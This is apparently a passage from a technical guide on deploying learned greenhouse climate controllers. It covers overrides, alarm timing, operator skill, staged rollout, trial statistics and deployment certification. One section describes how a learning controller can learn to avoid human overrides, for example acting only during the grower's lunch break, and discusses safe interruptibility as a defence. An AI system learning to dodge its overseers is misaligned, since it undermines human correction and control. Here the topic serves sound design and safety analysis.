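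### What a working override needs

A person's command must take priority over the learned controller's. Suppose a grower opens a vent at 14:00 from a screen that writes to the same setting as the controller. The controller closes the vent at its next decision, at 14:05. To prevent this, the override should stay in force until the grower releases it, and the system should check for it after all other control software has run. The override should not take priority over the interlocks, though, because a tired person shouldn't be able to relight a boiler whose pressure is too high.

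The override also has to work when the controller's computer or network fails. *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that few organisations can reach their critical infrastructure right away when the main network fails. The Auckland chicken farm lost its alarm because a router had no backup power. A hand switch connected directly to the vent motor avoids both problems if someone can reach it.

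Remote override saves a trip to the site but gives attackers another way in. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, runs an annual survey of people who protect industrial control systems. Christopher (2025) reports in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that 22% of 330 respondents had an incident in the past year, and that half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. At most 13% had fully introduced stricter protections such as approving each remote session as it starts.

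A manual takeover, like a switch to a backup controller, should start from the current settings. Otherwise, if the learned controller has set the pipes to 55°C and the manual panel is still set to 35°C from its last use, switching to manual will lower the target by 20°C. The panel should also show what the controller has done over the past hour.

The grower should also know what the greenhouse will do if they press the override button and then do nothing else. A thermostat that heats below one temperature and ventilates above another is a safe fallback in both winter and summer. A fixed vent position is not, because closed vents that protect the crop in January can kill it in July.

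An alarm should name the fault and the first thing to do about it. "Air at 16°C, heating on, pipes cold: check boiler" will get a faster response than "Climate deviation". The people who receive the alarm need to have practised that response, preferably at night.

### The timing test

An override can prevent damage only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}}+t_{\text{recover}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

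Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the fault to the alarm, and $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time the person takes to notice the alarm, reach the controls and find the problem. The recovery time $t_{\text{recover}}$ runs until the temperature stops falling, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the fault to the damage.

Suppose the heating in the example greenhouse fails when the air is at 20°C, and the air then cools by 0.2°C a minute. This is close to the initial rate on the −5°C night with the vents shut. Real cooling slows as the air gets colder, so assuming a constant rate is slightly cautious. The air reaches 10°C after 50 minutes. The grower needs 15 minutes to respond, and the heating needs another 10 to take effect.

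| Alarm set at | Sounds after | Time left | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 10 min | 40 min | 25 min | 15 min |
| 16°C | 20 min | 30 min | 25 min | 5 min |
| 15°C | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min | None |
| 13°C | 35 min | 15 min | 25 min | 10 min too late |

An alarm at 16°C leaves a margin of five minutes, and small delays can use that up. If the alarm software checks the temperature only every five minutes, the air may drop below 16°C just after one check and be at 15°C by the next, which leaves no margin. The New Zealand grower who needed about 15 minutes to open one vent by hand would also have had no margin if restoring the heat had taken as long.

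The response time should be how long a person takes to respond on a bad night, not the average. A grower who usually arrives in 15 minutes but occasionally sleeps through the first call and takes 25 will lose the crop when that happens, even though the average is fast enough.

Setting the alarm at a higher temperature gives the grower more time to respond but causes more false alarms. The typical tomato rules described earlier let the night air fall to 16.5°C before the heating comes on, so an alarm at 16°C would sound on many ordinary nights. If the alarm sounds 40 times in a winter and only two of those are real faults, the grower will stop hurrying to respond. An alarm that sounds only when the heating has been on for several minutes and the air is still cooling would cause fewer false alarms.

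A learned controller that saves energy by keeping the greenhouse cooler at night also leaves the grower less time to correct its mistakes. If the air cools by 0.2°C a minute, it takes 32.5 minutes to fall from 16.5°C to 10°C, compared with 50 minutes from 20°C. The owner should therefore repeat the timing test whenever the controller's policy changes.

For some faults, no alarm setting gives the grower enough time to respond. If the heating stops while the vents are open, the grower has about 15 minutes but would need 25, even if the alarm sounded at once.

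### Complacency and loss of skill

The timing test assumes that a person who arrives in time will do the right thing. The best-known argument against that assumption is in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The designer automates whatever is easy to automate and leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support.

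One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. According to Bainbridge, the operator needs manual skill to stabilise the process and a good understanding of it to diagnose the fault. Both come from running the plant, which the operator no longer does. In a passage quoted on the flying blog Inner Airmanship (2018), she warns that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced, and may set the process oscillating when they take over. In the greenhouse, the operator could overheat the pipes, then open the vents too far, then overheat the pipes again.

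The operator also usually takes over when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running. The blog's author, a pilot, contrasts this with switching off an autopilot by choice, when the pilot already knows what the aircraft is doing. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. The 15 minutes in the timing test must include that time as well as the walk to the greenhouse.

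Experiments support the concern about monitoring. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did some simulated cockpit tasks by hand while software watched for system faults, which it sometimes missed. The volunteers caught far fewer of these misses when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the system was their only task, they did well with either kind of software. A grower almost always has other work to do, and a good controller is consistently reliable, the same combination under which volunteers missed the most faults.

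The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking flying also requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If growers are similar, they will remember how to open a vent but may be slow to realise the thermometer is wrong.

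There is still a case for giving people a part in control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a liability to eliminate, even though few of their solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. This seems right for faults that nobody planned for. But a person can adapt to a fault only after noticing it, and improvising is easier for someone who has run the plant recently.

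### How long people could run a plant by hand

Some overrides last for days, for instance while a supplier works out why a controller failed. A SANS Institute survey published on 10 November 2026 suggests that few industrial sites are ready for this. Only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they could partly do so, and 40% didn't know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

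The question was about recovery from cyberattacks, but a plant that had to disconnect a learned controller and its supervisory software would be in much the same position. A greenhouse with a working conventional backup would be better off, because people would only have to supervise the backup instead of setting every vent themselves.

The 40% is harder to interpret. Zorz describes the 696 respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals, and in the previous year's survey the most common jobs were in security. A security analyst may not know what the operators can do. The survey therefore shows that many organisations haven't settled whether their plants could run by hand, or haven't told the people responsible for protecting them, but it doesn't show that 85%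 of plants would fail.

Other SANS surveys give higher figures for different questions. In one, 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run manually without their usual control screens. In the 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual mode during an attack. Neither question specified 48 hours, and it's much easier to run a plant by hand for an afternoon than for two days and nights, so the fall from 56% to 15% doesn't mean that plants have lost most of their ability to run manually.

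Senior managers were far more confident. SANS asked them separately what would happen if an attack took over the company's whole office IT system, and every one who answered expected production to continue. Of these, 38% expected it to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% to manage for a time with manual controls. Hinton points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many managers responded. Only 58% of the managers' emergency exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, while 83% required office IT security staff, so many exercises may leave out the people who would have to operate the valves.

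Often very few people have this knowledge. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. This is a particular problem for a greenhouse that installs a learned controller because its experienced grower is about to retire. The controller may copy the grower's usual settings, but it can't replace the grower's knowledge of what to do when the boiler fails.

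Practice probably helps, although the evidence is weak. In Christopher's 2025 report, organisations that included frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report that they were well prepared. The organisations rated themselves, and well-run ones may be more likely both to hold such exercises and to be ready.

A grower can get better evidence from two simple drills. Once a month, on a mild day, one person runs the greenhouse by hand all day while another watches. Once a season, someone triggers the alarm at night without warning and times how long the pipes take to warm up. These measured times then replace the guesses in the timing test.

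### Dividing faults between backups and people

A common answer to these problems is to have automatic backups handle fast faults and people handle slow ones. In the example greenhouse, the timing test gives the boundary between fast and slow faults.

| Fault | Time to harm | First response | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller opens the vents and stops the heating on a freezing night | About 15 minutes | Backup shuts the vents and restores the heating | Finds the cause and decides when to switch back |
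| Boiler fails with the vents shut | About 50 minutes | Standby heater, if there is one, and an alarm | Restarts the boiler or finds another source of heat |
| Air stays too humid | Days | Alarm the same day | Inspects the crop and changes the target |
| Thermometer slowly drifts | Possibly weeks | Automatic comparison with a second thermometer | Checks both and replaces the faulty one |

A backup controller handles bad commands well because it can reverse them within one check, faster than any grower could react. It is less useful when equipment breaks, because it can't produce heat if the boiler has failed. In that case, the owner needs either a second heater or someone close enough to pass the timing test.

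If the backup handles every urgent fault, the grower gets even less practice, yet must still deal with the rare fault that neither controller can handle. Bainbridge predicted this problem, arguing that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Slow faults are also the ones people are likely to miss. Nobody glancing at a screen notices a thermometer that drifts by 0.1°C a week. For these faults, it makes more sense to give the grower fixed tasks, such as checking the instruments every Monday and looking for mould every morning, than to ask for constant vigilance. A person doing a scheduled check has one thing to look for, a little like the volunteers whose only task was to watch the system.

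### Learning from corrections

If the controller is still learning, each override also affects what it learns. This can be useful, because a correction shows a better action in a state where the controller was doing badly.

Robotics researchers already train robots with a human supervisor, who watches the robot and steers it out of trouble by remote control. The robot learns from the corrected movements. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, object that the supervisor gets tired, reacts at varying speeds and costs money for every hour of training. They replaced the supervisor with software that guides the arm back whenever it strays too far from a single recorded demonstration. If the arm gets stuck, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The software stops making corrections once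 the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of them.

On five of six real tasks, such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer, this method achieved a perfect success rate with no more training time than human supervision needed. After eight minutes of training, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts to insert a plug with automatic corrections, but failed all 50 with neither human nor automatic corrections. A greenhouse's conventional controller could provide corrections in a similar way, although there is no single path to return to because the right settings change with the weather.

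Advice from people can also be wrong. In *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control*, Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deliberately imperfect advice, using a simulated lettuce greenhouse and simulated growers. The growers' advice aimed for the fastest growth at that moment, while the controller's goal was profit. A controller trained only to please these growers earned 0.71 guilders per square metre, compared with 1.91 for one trained without them.

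The advice helped when it influenced which actions the controller tried during training. At each step, with a fixed probability β, the software combined the grower's preferences with the controller's own before choosing an action. The controller still received the true reward for the result, so it could learn when the advice was bad. This method raised profit by 8.4%. A variant that sometimes replaced the controller's action with the one the grower was expected to rate highest raised profit by 6.8%.

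When the advice changed the reward, it did harm. The controller then learned from

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta F(s,a)$$

where r is the true reward and F is the software's estimate of the grower's rating, from −1 for bad to 1 for good. Suppose one action earns 0.1 less than another but gets a rating of 1 instead of −1. With β at 0.2, the worse action comes out 0.3 ahead, and the controller learns to prefer it. Profit fell by 9.4%, even though the researchers reduced β to zero for the last fifth of training.

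The gains are probably smaller than they look. Xiao and colleagues tried four starting values of β and reported the best result for each method. For the most successful method, the gains were 4.7%, 2.1%, 8.4% and 3.7%. A grower wouldn't know in advance which value to choose. The researchers also suggest the benefit may depend on the learning algorithm they used.

The simulated growers also gave advice at each of the 400,000 steps during which the controller used it. At ten seconds per answer, a real grower would need about 1,100 hours. Xiao and colleagues expect growers to find the job abstract, tedious and exhausting, so they trained a network to predict the advice from fewer answers. Requesting answers at the steps with the largest expected error, rather than at random, improved predictions of advice about actions but made little difference for ratings of past actions.

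### Learning to avoid being overridden

A controller may also learn to avoid the override itself. Suppose that on damp mornings it can leave the vents shut, which is worth 9, or open them. Opening them earns 1 immediately and leads to a state where keeping them open is worth 10 and closing them is worth 4. The grower dislikes the draught and closes them half the time. What the controller learns depends on which target it uses to estimate the value of opening the vents:

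$$y_{\text{Q}}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad y_{\text{Sarsa}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning computes its target from the best next action, regardless of who chooses the action applied. Without discounting, it values opening the vents at 1 + 10 = 11 and continues to open them. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action that the plant actually took next. Its average target is 1 + (10 + 4)/2 = 8, so it learns to leave the vents shut. Because the state includes the time of day, Sarsa might also learn to open them only during the grower's lunch break.

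*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a learner as safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the policy it eventually learns. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, given suitable exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't, though a small change fixes it. The proofs assume a finite number of states and unlimited time to try every action in each one, which no greenhouse can provide. They also don't cover the algorithm in the lettuce experiment, which, like Sarsa, learns from the actions actually taken.

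A safely interruptible controller learns the policy it would have learned if nobody had ever intervened, whether or not that policy is good. The owner wants this if the grower closed the vents because someone was working underneath them that morning. But if the grower closed them because cold draughts damage the seedlings, and the reward ignores this damage, the controller will keep proposing to open them. The owner then has to correct the reward or add a limit.

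The software can't distinguish these cases by the override alone, so the grower should record a reason for each override. Until someone has reviewed those reasons, it is safest to keep the policy fixed and leave the overrides out of its training data.

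## Handing over control in stages and deciding whether to proceed

Once the policy, its limits, a backup and the override are ready, the owner has to decide how much of the plant the software may run, and when. Owners reduce the risk of a false go, which means deploying a controller that is in fact unsafe, by handing over control in stages. Each stage puts a little more at risk and provides evidence that earlier stages couldn't.

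A learned controller is usually tested on records and simulators first, then run in shadow mode, then in advisory mode, and then given control within narrow bounds and later within wider ones. Published sequences vary. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, adds a physical test rig between the simulator and shadow mode. *Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, starts with advisory mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows full deployment only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback to the previous controller.

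### Tests on records and simulators

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records that a different policy produced. It puts nothing at risk. The most direct method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

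Here N is the number of recorded days, $G_i$ is the return on day i, and H is the number of decisions in a day. Each fraction is the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy μ took it.

Suppose the example greenhouse's old system chose between two pipe temperatures at random, with equal probability, at each of its 288 daily decisions. If a new policy picks the hotter pipes 55% of the time, the small difference at each decision compounds over the day, and a thousand recorded days hold only about as much information about the new policy as 57 days of running it. If the new policy picks the hotter pipes 60% of the time, it would take about 80,000 recorded days, or 220 years, to match one day of running it.

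*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this the curse of horizon. The method also fails on records produced by a fixed rule, because they contain no alternative actions. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes research that works within this limit by evaluating only policies "adjacent" to current practice.

Fitted Q-evaluation learns a Q-function for the new policy from the records, so it does not need the weights. However, *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its estimates can be badly biased where the records poorly cover the new policy's states and actions.

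A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows that both methods can mislead. They were used to rank six pricing policies for a shop from 500 recorded runs of 40 decisions each. When the records came from random discounts, they included every possible action, yet fitted Q-evaluation's ranking was almost uncorrelated with the true ranking (−0.04). Importance sampling's estimate for the best policy rested on the equivalent of only 1.5 runs. That policy never offered discounts, which changed what customers expected, and the random records included few customers with those expectations. Using records from a mixture of seven past policies instead raised fitted Q-evaluation's correlation to 0.70.

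For a greenhouse, this suggests that records from several seasons under different rules may be more useful than records from one rule with random variation added. Few growers have such records, so a good score from off-policy evaluation is a weak reason to proceed, though a bad score is a better reason to stop and look for the cause.

Luo and colleagues found a more practical test for their cooling controller. Their model predicted energy use well on the old records but ignored the controller's actions, because the old rules had hardly varied those actions. The engineers therefore listed a few dozen relationships known from physics and past data, such as how energy use should respond when the chilled-water setpoint rises by half a degree Fahrenheit. They changed one action at a time and compared the model's predicted response with the expected one. They used the average discrepancy as the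 main criterion for releasing a new model. The test catches a model that has a known effect backwards, but it can't catch errors in relationships that aren't on the list.

Engineers can also replay old records through the controller. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a replay of real production batches in which the controller recommends an action at each step, but the next state always comes from the record. This tests individual decisions but not their accumulated effect. If a greenhouse controller recommended pipes 5°C too cold all night, the replay would still use the recorded air temperatures, so engineers would not see the air getting colder.

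A simulator does show the accumulated effect, and engineers can add faults to it. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) simulated a submarine's reactor cooling after a pump failure. Their controller kept the coolant below its limit from a range of starting temperatures and tilt angles, and it cut the heating when a heat exchanger failed. They had trained it with thermometer errors of up to 1°C, and the coolant exceeded the limit when they tested it with larger errors. From a result like this, the owner knows to check whether the real plant's thermometers are accurate to within 1°C.

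Simulation can overstate how well a controller will perform in a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating simulator whose gas and electricity totals came within 6% of measurements over two days. The controller trained in it ran stably in the factory but performed well below its simulated level.

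### Shadow mode and advisory mode

In shadow mode, the baseline runs the plant while the learned controller receives live data and logs its proposals. This tests for problems that a simulator tends to leave out, such as missing readings, late data, mislabelled units and slow computers. In two weeks, the example greenhouse would log 4,032 proposals. The grower can't read them all, but can review the largest disagreements with the baseline and every proposal that the safety filter would have corrected.

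In shadow mode, as in a replay, the baseline determines every state the controller sees. The log shows what the controller would do in a greenhouse run by the baseline, so any saving calculated from it is a prediction. *LC-Opt* therefore overstates what shadow mode offers by describing it as a way for operators to verify performance on real data without risk. Engineers must also feed the controller the baseline's actual settings as its "previous settings", or its proposals will be based on pipe temperatures that never occurred.

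Some evidence suggests that shadow mode finds faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents such as robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retries, a fault that appeared only under live timing.

In advisory mode, an operator sees each recommendation and decides whether to apply it. This is the first stage in which the controller's choices affect the physical system. Because the operator must approve each action, this mode suits only slow decisions, such as setting the night's target temperature. Refusals are especially useful because they can show engineers limits that nobody had written down. For example, a grower might reject a cool night because the seedlings were planted yesterday.

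Results from advisory mode are poor evidence of a controller's performance, because operators tend to apply the advice they already agree with. If the grower follows the advice on mild nights and ignores it on freezing ones, heating costs will look low on the nights it was followed, whether or not the advice was good. Showing advice on randomly chosen days removes this bias, provided that all of those days are compared with the rest, including days when the grower ignored the advice. This comparison measures the value of offering advice, which may differ from the value of automatic control.

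### Control within bounds

The controller next runs part of the plant by itself, within limits much tighter than the permanent ones. In the greenhouse, it might set the pipe temperature within 3°C of the baseline's setting, in one compartment, during the day, with the grower on site. For the first time, its decisions affect the conditions it later responds to, so the owner can see whether it oscillates, drifts towards a limit or wears out the boiler with frequent starts.

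Good behaviour within narrow bounds is weak evidence of how the controller will behave at settings outside them. It is also weak evidence of potential savings, because the controller can't improve much on the baseline while it can barely depart from it. The owner should then widen one bound at a time, so that the cause is easier to find if something goes wrong.

*BALLAST* (2026) sets unusually specific conditions for handing over control, though it describes a security system rather than a learned controller. The system keeps changing a plant's configuration to frustrate attackers. At a new site, it observes for 14 days, and its model's prediction error must stay below a set level for seven consecutive days. It then operates for 14 days with double the safety margin and half the normal maximum frequency. Any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration and alerts the operator. Full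 operation requires 5,000 consecutive changes without a violation.

These conditions are clear enough for anyone to check, but the last step both halves the safety margin and doubles the maximum frequency. The 5,000 clean changes all took place with the larger margin, so they are weak evidence about the smaller one.

Conditions for the example greenhouse might look like this, with invented figures:

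| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Records and simulator | Known effects have the right direction; air stays above 10°C in the coldest recorded weeks, even with a faulty thermometer | A test fails: retrain or correct the simulator |
| Shadow mode | 14 days with at least 99.9% of decisions on time and every large disagreement explained | Proposals remain unexplained: return to the simulator |
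| Advisory mode | 30 recommendations reviewed and every refusal resolved | A refusal reveals a missing limit: add it and repeat shadow mode |
| Narrow bounds | 30 days, including five freezing nights, with no backup takeover caused by the controller | One such takeover: return to shadow mode |
| Wider bounds | The same test after each widening | One such takeover: restore the previous bounds |

The requirement for freezing nights matters more than the number of days. If the winter has fewer than five freezing nights, the controller should stay within narrow bounds on cold nights until the next winter.

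Backup takeovers need particular attention where the learned controller resumes control automatically. In the factory that Lademann and colleagues describe, the old rules serve as the backup and take over when a storage tank's temperature leaves its limits. The learned controller resumes once the temperature recovers. This keeps the heat on, but the learned controller could trigger the backup every night without anyone noticing. During these early stages, a person should approve each return to the learned controller, as in the original Simplex design.

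### Comparing two controllers fairly

A live controller can still be worse than the one it replaced. Comparing this winter's bills with last winter's won't reliably show which is better, because the weather, the crop and the building all change. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling trials in real buildings. They judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates. They recommend measuring the baseline in the same building and testing for at least seven days, ideally a month or longer.

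The usual solution is to alternate the two controllers, for example by day, so that both run in similar weather. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to trials from around 1940 that switched dairy cows between diets.

The main difficulty is carryover. If the baseline leaves the greenhouse warm at midnight, the learned controller starts the day with heat it didn't have to supply. If energy use approaches its new level gradually after each daily switch, with the greenhouse's two-hour time constant, a true saving of 10% would appear as about 8.3%. Discarding the first two hours after each switch, as Luo and colleagues did, would raise the estimate to 9.3%. Discarding six hours would raise it to 9.9% but lose a quarter of the data.

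Hu and Wager show that discarding data is worthwhile in long experiments. Halving the error takes a trial about eight times as long if all the data are kept, but only slightly more than four times as long if some are discarded. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) warns against switching much too rarely. If carryover lasts a minute, hour-long periods waste most of the information the trial could have produced.

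Hu and Wager's analysis assumes that the effects of past settings fade. That assumption fits heating use but not yield, because tomatoes take weeks to develop. With daily switching, both controllers would affect every fruit. To compare yields, the grower needs to run the controllers in parallel zones, one in each, for a whole crop.

When controllers are compared in separate zones, one zone may get more sun, so the controllers should swap zones for the next crop. Heat also leaks through shared walls, so a controller that keeps its zone cool may appear to save energy because heat flows in from the zone next door. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend controlling the whole building or a well-insulated part of it, or else including this heat flow in the calculation.

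Alternation rarely balances the weather perfectly. Suppose the controllers ran for 100 hours each:

| | Cold hours | Power when cold | Mild hours | Power when mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 100 kW | 70 | 40 kW | 58 kW |
| Learned | 60 | 95 kW | 40 | 38 kW | 72 kW |

The learned controller appears to use 24% more power, although it uses 5% less in both kinds of weather. To deal with this, Luo and colleagues grouped hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and then averaged the differences. A grower should adjust only for conditions that the controller can't change, such as outdoor temperature and sunshine. Adjusting for indoor temperature could hide that a controller saved energy by letting the crop get cold.

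The trial also has to be long enough to detect the saving. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 10% (one standard deviation) after adjustment for weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5% saving at the usual 95% confidence level, the grower needs about 63 days under each controller, or four months in total. If narrow bounds limit the saving to 2%, the trial would take more than two years. Halving the leftover variation through better adjustment would cut the required time to a quarter.

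Before the trial starts, the owner should write down its main measure, its length and the rules for excluding data. With five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a benefit or harm that doesn't exist. Mulayim and colleagues excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation from their analysis of a month in the Indiana house, which left 23 days. That is reasonable for estimating energy use, but an owner who wants to know how reliable a controller is has to count the excluded days.

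The results of even a well-run trial apply only to the conditions it covered. Hu and Wager point out that estimating the effect in July from an experiment run in December requires further assumptions.

### What a clean record proves

Safety is harder to measure than energy, because the failures that matter should be rare. Suppose each day has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of n days without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean days leave open at 95% confidence:

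$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Days without a failure | Daily failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 365 | 0.8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A controller that fails once a month on average could therefore still complete a 90-day crop without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one day in 1,000, the grower would need about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years. If the controller fails once in the first 90 days, the upper limit on its daily failure rate rises from 3.3% to about 5.2%.

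Assuming that days are independent and identical usually makes the record look better than it is. If failures happen only on freezing nights and the crop went through ten of them, the grower has ten relevant trials, not 90. Ten nights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 26% per freezing night.

Running the same controller in 30 greenhouses for 100 days would produce 3,000 greenhouse-days of operation. But if the greenhouses share a climate and a software fault, they may all fail on the same night, so the record is equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

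The owner can learn faster from near misses, such as filter corrections, backup takeovers and nights when the air came within 2°C of the limit, which are common enough to count within a month. These counts don't give the rate of real failures, because the fault that ruins a crop may produce no near misses.

No practical trial can show that a learned controller is safe enough on its own for a plant where one failure would be a disaster. Engineers have to get most of their assurance from the backup and the limits, which they can test directly by triggering them.

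### DEPLOY-RL: certifying a policy in simulation

Simulators can easily produce thousands of days of simulated operation, so another approach is to make the decision statistically before the policy reaches the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to deploy a trained policy, reject it or abstain. If the decision is to abstain, a conventional controller runs the plant.

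The owner first specifies a deployment contract, which states the conditions the policy must handle, the probability of each, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% in the paper), the statistical risk level (10%) and the fallback controller. The paper's contract mixes 70% normal conditions with 30% stressful ones, such as noisy sensors, delayed actions and drift.

Each simulated run of policy π under conditions x gets a score:

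$$f_\pi(x)=1-\big(0.5\,v+0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}+0.2\,t_{\text{rec}}/H\big)$$

Here v is the share of violations, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the share of the run spent recovering. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A run with 10% violations, a CVaR of 0.3 and 20% of its time spent recovering scores 0.82, so it passes. An owner who considers any violation dangerous would need a stricter score.

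The stress search then looks for the boundary between passing and failing conditions. A statistical model estimates the score μ(x) and its uncertainty σ(x) for conditions it hasn't tried, and the next simulation uses the conditions with the highest value of

$$a(x)=-|\mu(x)-0.8|+\beta\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

This favours conditions where the score is close to 0.8, the model's prediction is uncertain, and w is high, meaning that the conditions are likely under the contract. The weights β and γ balance these aims. The search needed 152 simulated runs on average, compared with 185 to 320 for the competing searches.

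A neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. To find out how far this prediction can be trusted, Jang and colleagues used a technique called conformal calibration. They took 500 other policies and tested each in fresh conditions drawn from the contract. They set y to 1 if a policy failed in more than 5% of them and to 0 otherwise. Each policy's error is

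$$s=\max(0,\ y-\hat p)$$

Only underestimates count. A safe policy has an error of zero, while an unsafe policy with a predicted risk of 0.7 has an error of 0.3. Jang and colleagues sort the 500 errors from smallest to largest and take number ⌈0.9 × 501⌉, the 451st, as a safety margin q. The decision is then:

- deploy if $\hat p+q\le 0.05$
- reject if $\hat p>0.05$
- abstain otherwise.

With a margin of 0.03, for example, the method deploys a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.20. The method can't deploy any policy if the margin exceeds 0.05. To avoid that, at least 451 of the 500 calibration policies must either be safe or be unsafe with a predicted risk of at least 0.95, so the network has to be very good at recognising unsafe policies.

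If the new policy comes from the same pool as the other 500, its error exceeds q at most 10% of the time. The method deploys a policy only if its predicted risk is at most 0.05 − q, so an unsafe policy that is deployed has an error of at least 0.95 + q, well above q. This guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%.

The guarantee limits unsafe deployments to 10% of the policies examined, not 10% of those deployed. If the method examined 1,000 policies and deployed 200, 100 of those 200 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of the pool were unsafe to begin with, deploying every policy would meet it.

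The method performed better in tests than its guarantee requires. Jang and colleagues tested it on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Averaged over both, 4.4% of deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. The method deployed or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Without the option to abstain, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose to 16.4%.

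DEPLOY-RL's advantage over its closest competitor is smaller. In a separate comparison that adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies, DEPLOY-RL had a false-go rate of 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for an older search method with a similar decision step. The conventional controllers also did badly on the paper's safety score, with false-go rates of 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for robust MPC, a cautious form of MPC. The fallback when DEPLOY-RL abstains is a tightened version of robust MPC, so abstaining may be less safe than it sounds.

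The guarantee's most doubtful assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new policy must be like a random draw from the pool that supplied the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues built their pool from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds, which they call a practical approximation. They also say that policy selection breaks the assumption, and an owner will almost certainly select. Suppose 5% of policies are unsafe but pass certification, and the owner trains 20, tests them all and installs the most profitable one that passes. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is unsafe but passes. If unsafe policies earn more because they run closer to the limits, the owner may well choose one of them.

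The owner can avoid this by choosing one policy first, without looking at the certification results, and calibrating on other policies chosen in the same way. If each calibration policy is the best of 20, calibration alone requires training 10,000 policies.

The method also depends on the contract matching reality. When Jang and colleagues made actual conditions differ from the contract by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%. At 30% it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. They describe the method as a gate to use alongside shadow mode and checks on the simulator, which seems right. A rejection is a good reason not to proceed, and a decision to deploy justifies moving to shadow mode.

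### After launch

A controller that passed every stage can still become unsafe, often because its readings change. Before and during their trials, Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and sensors whose units didn't match those of the limits. Software can check for all of these. Their system filled short gaps with recent readings, and they turned the first building's problems into a checklist for the second.

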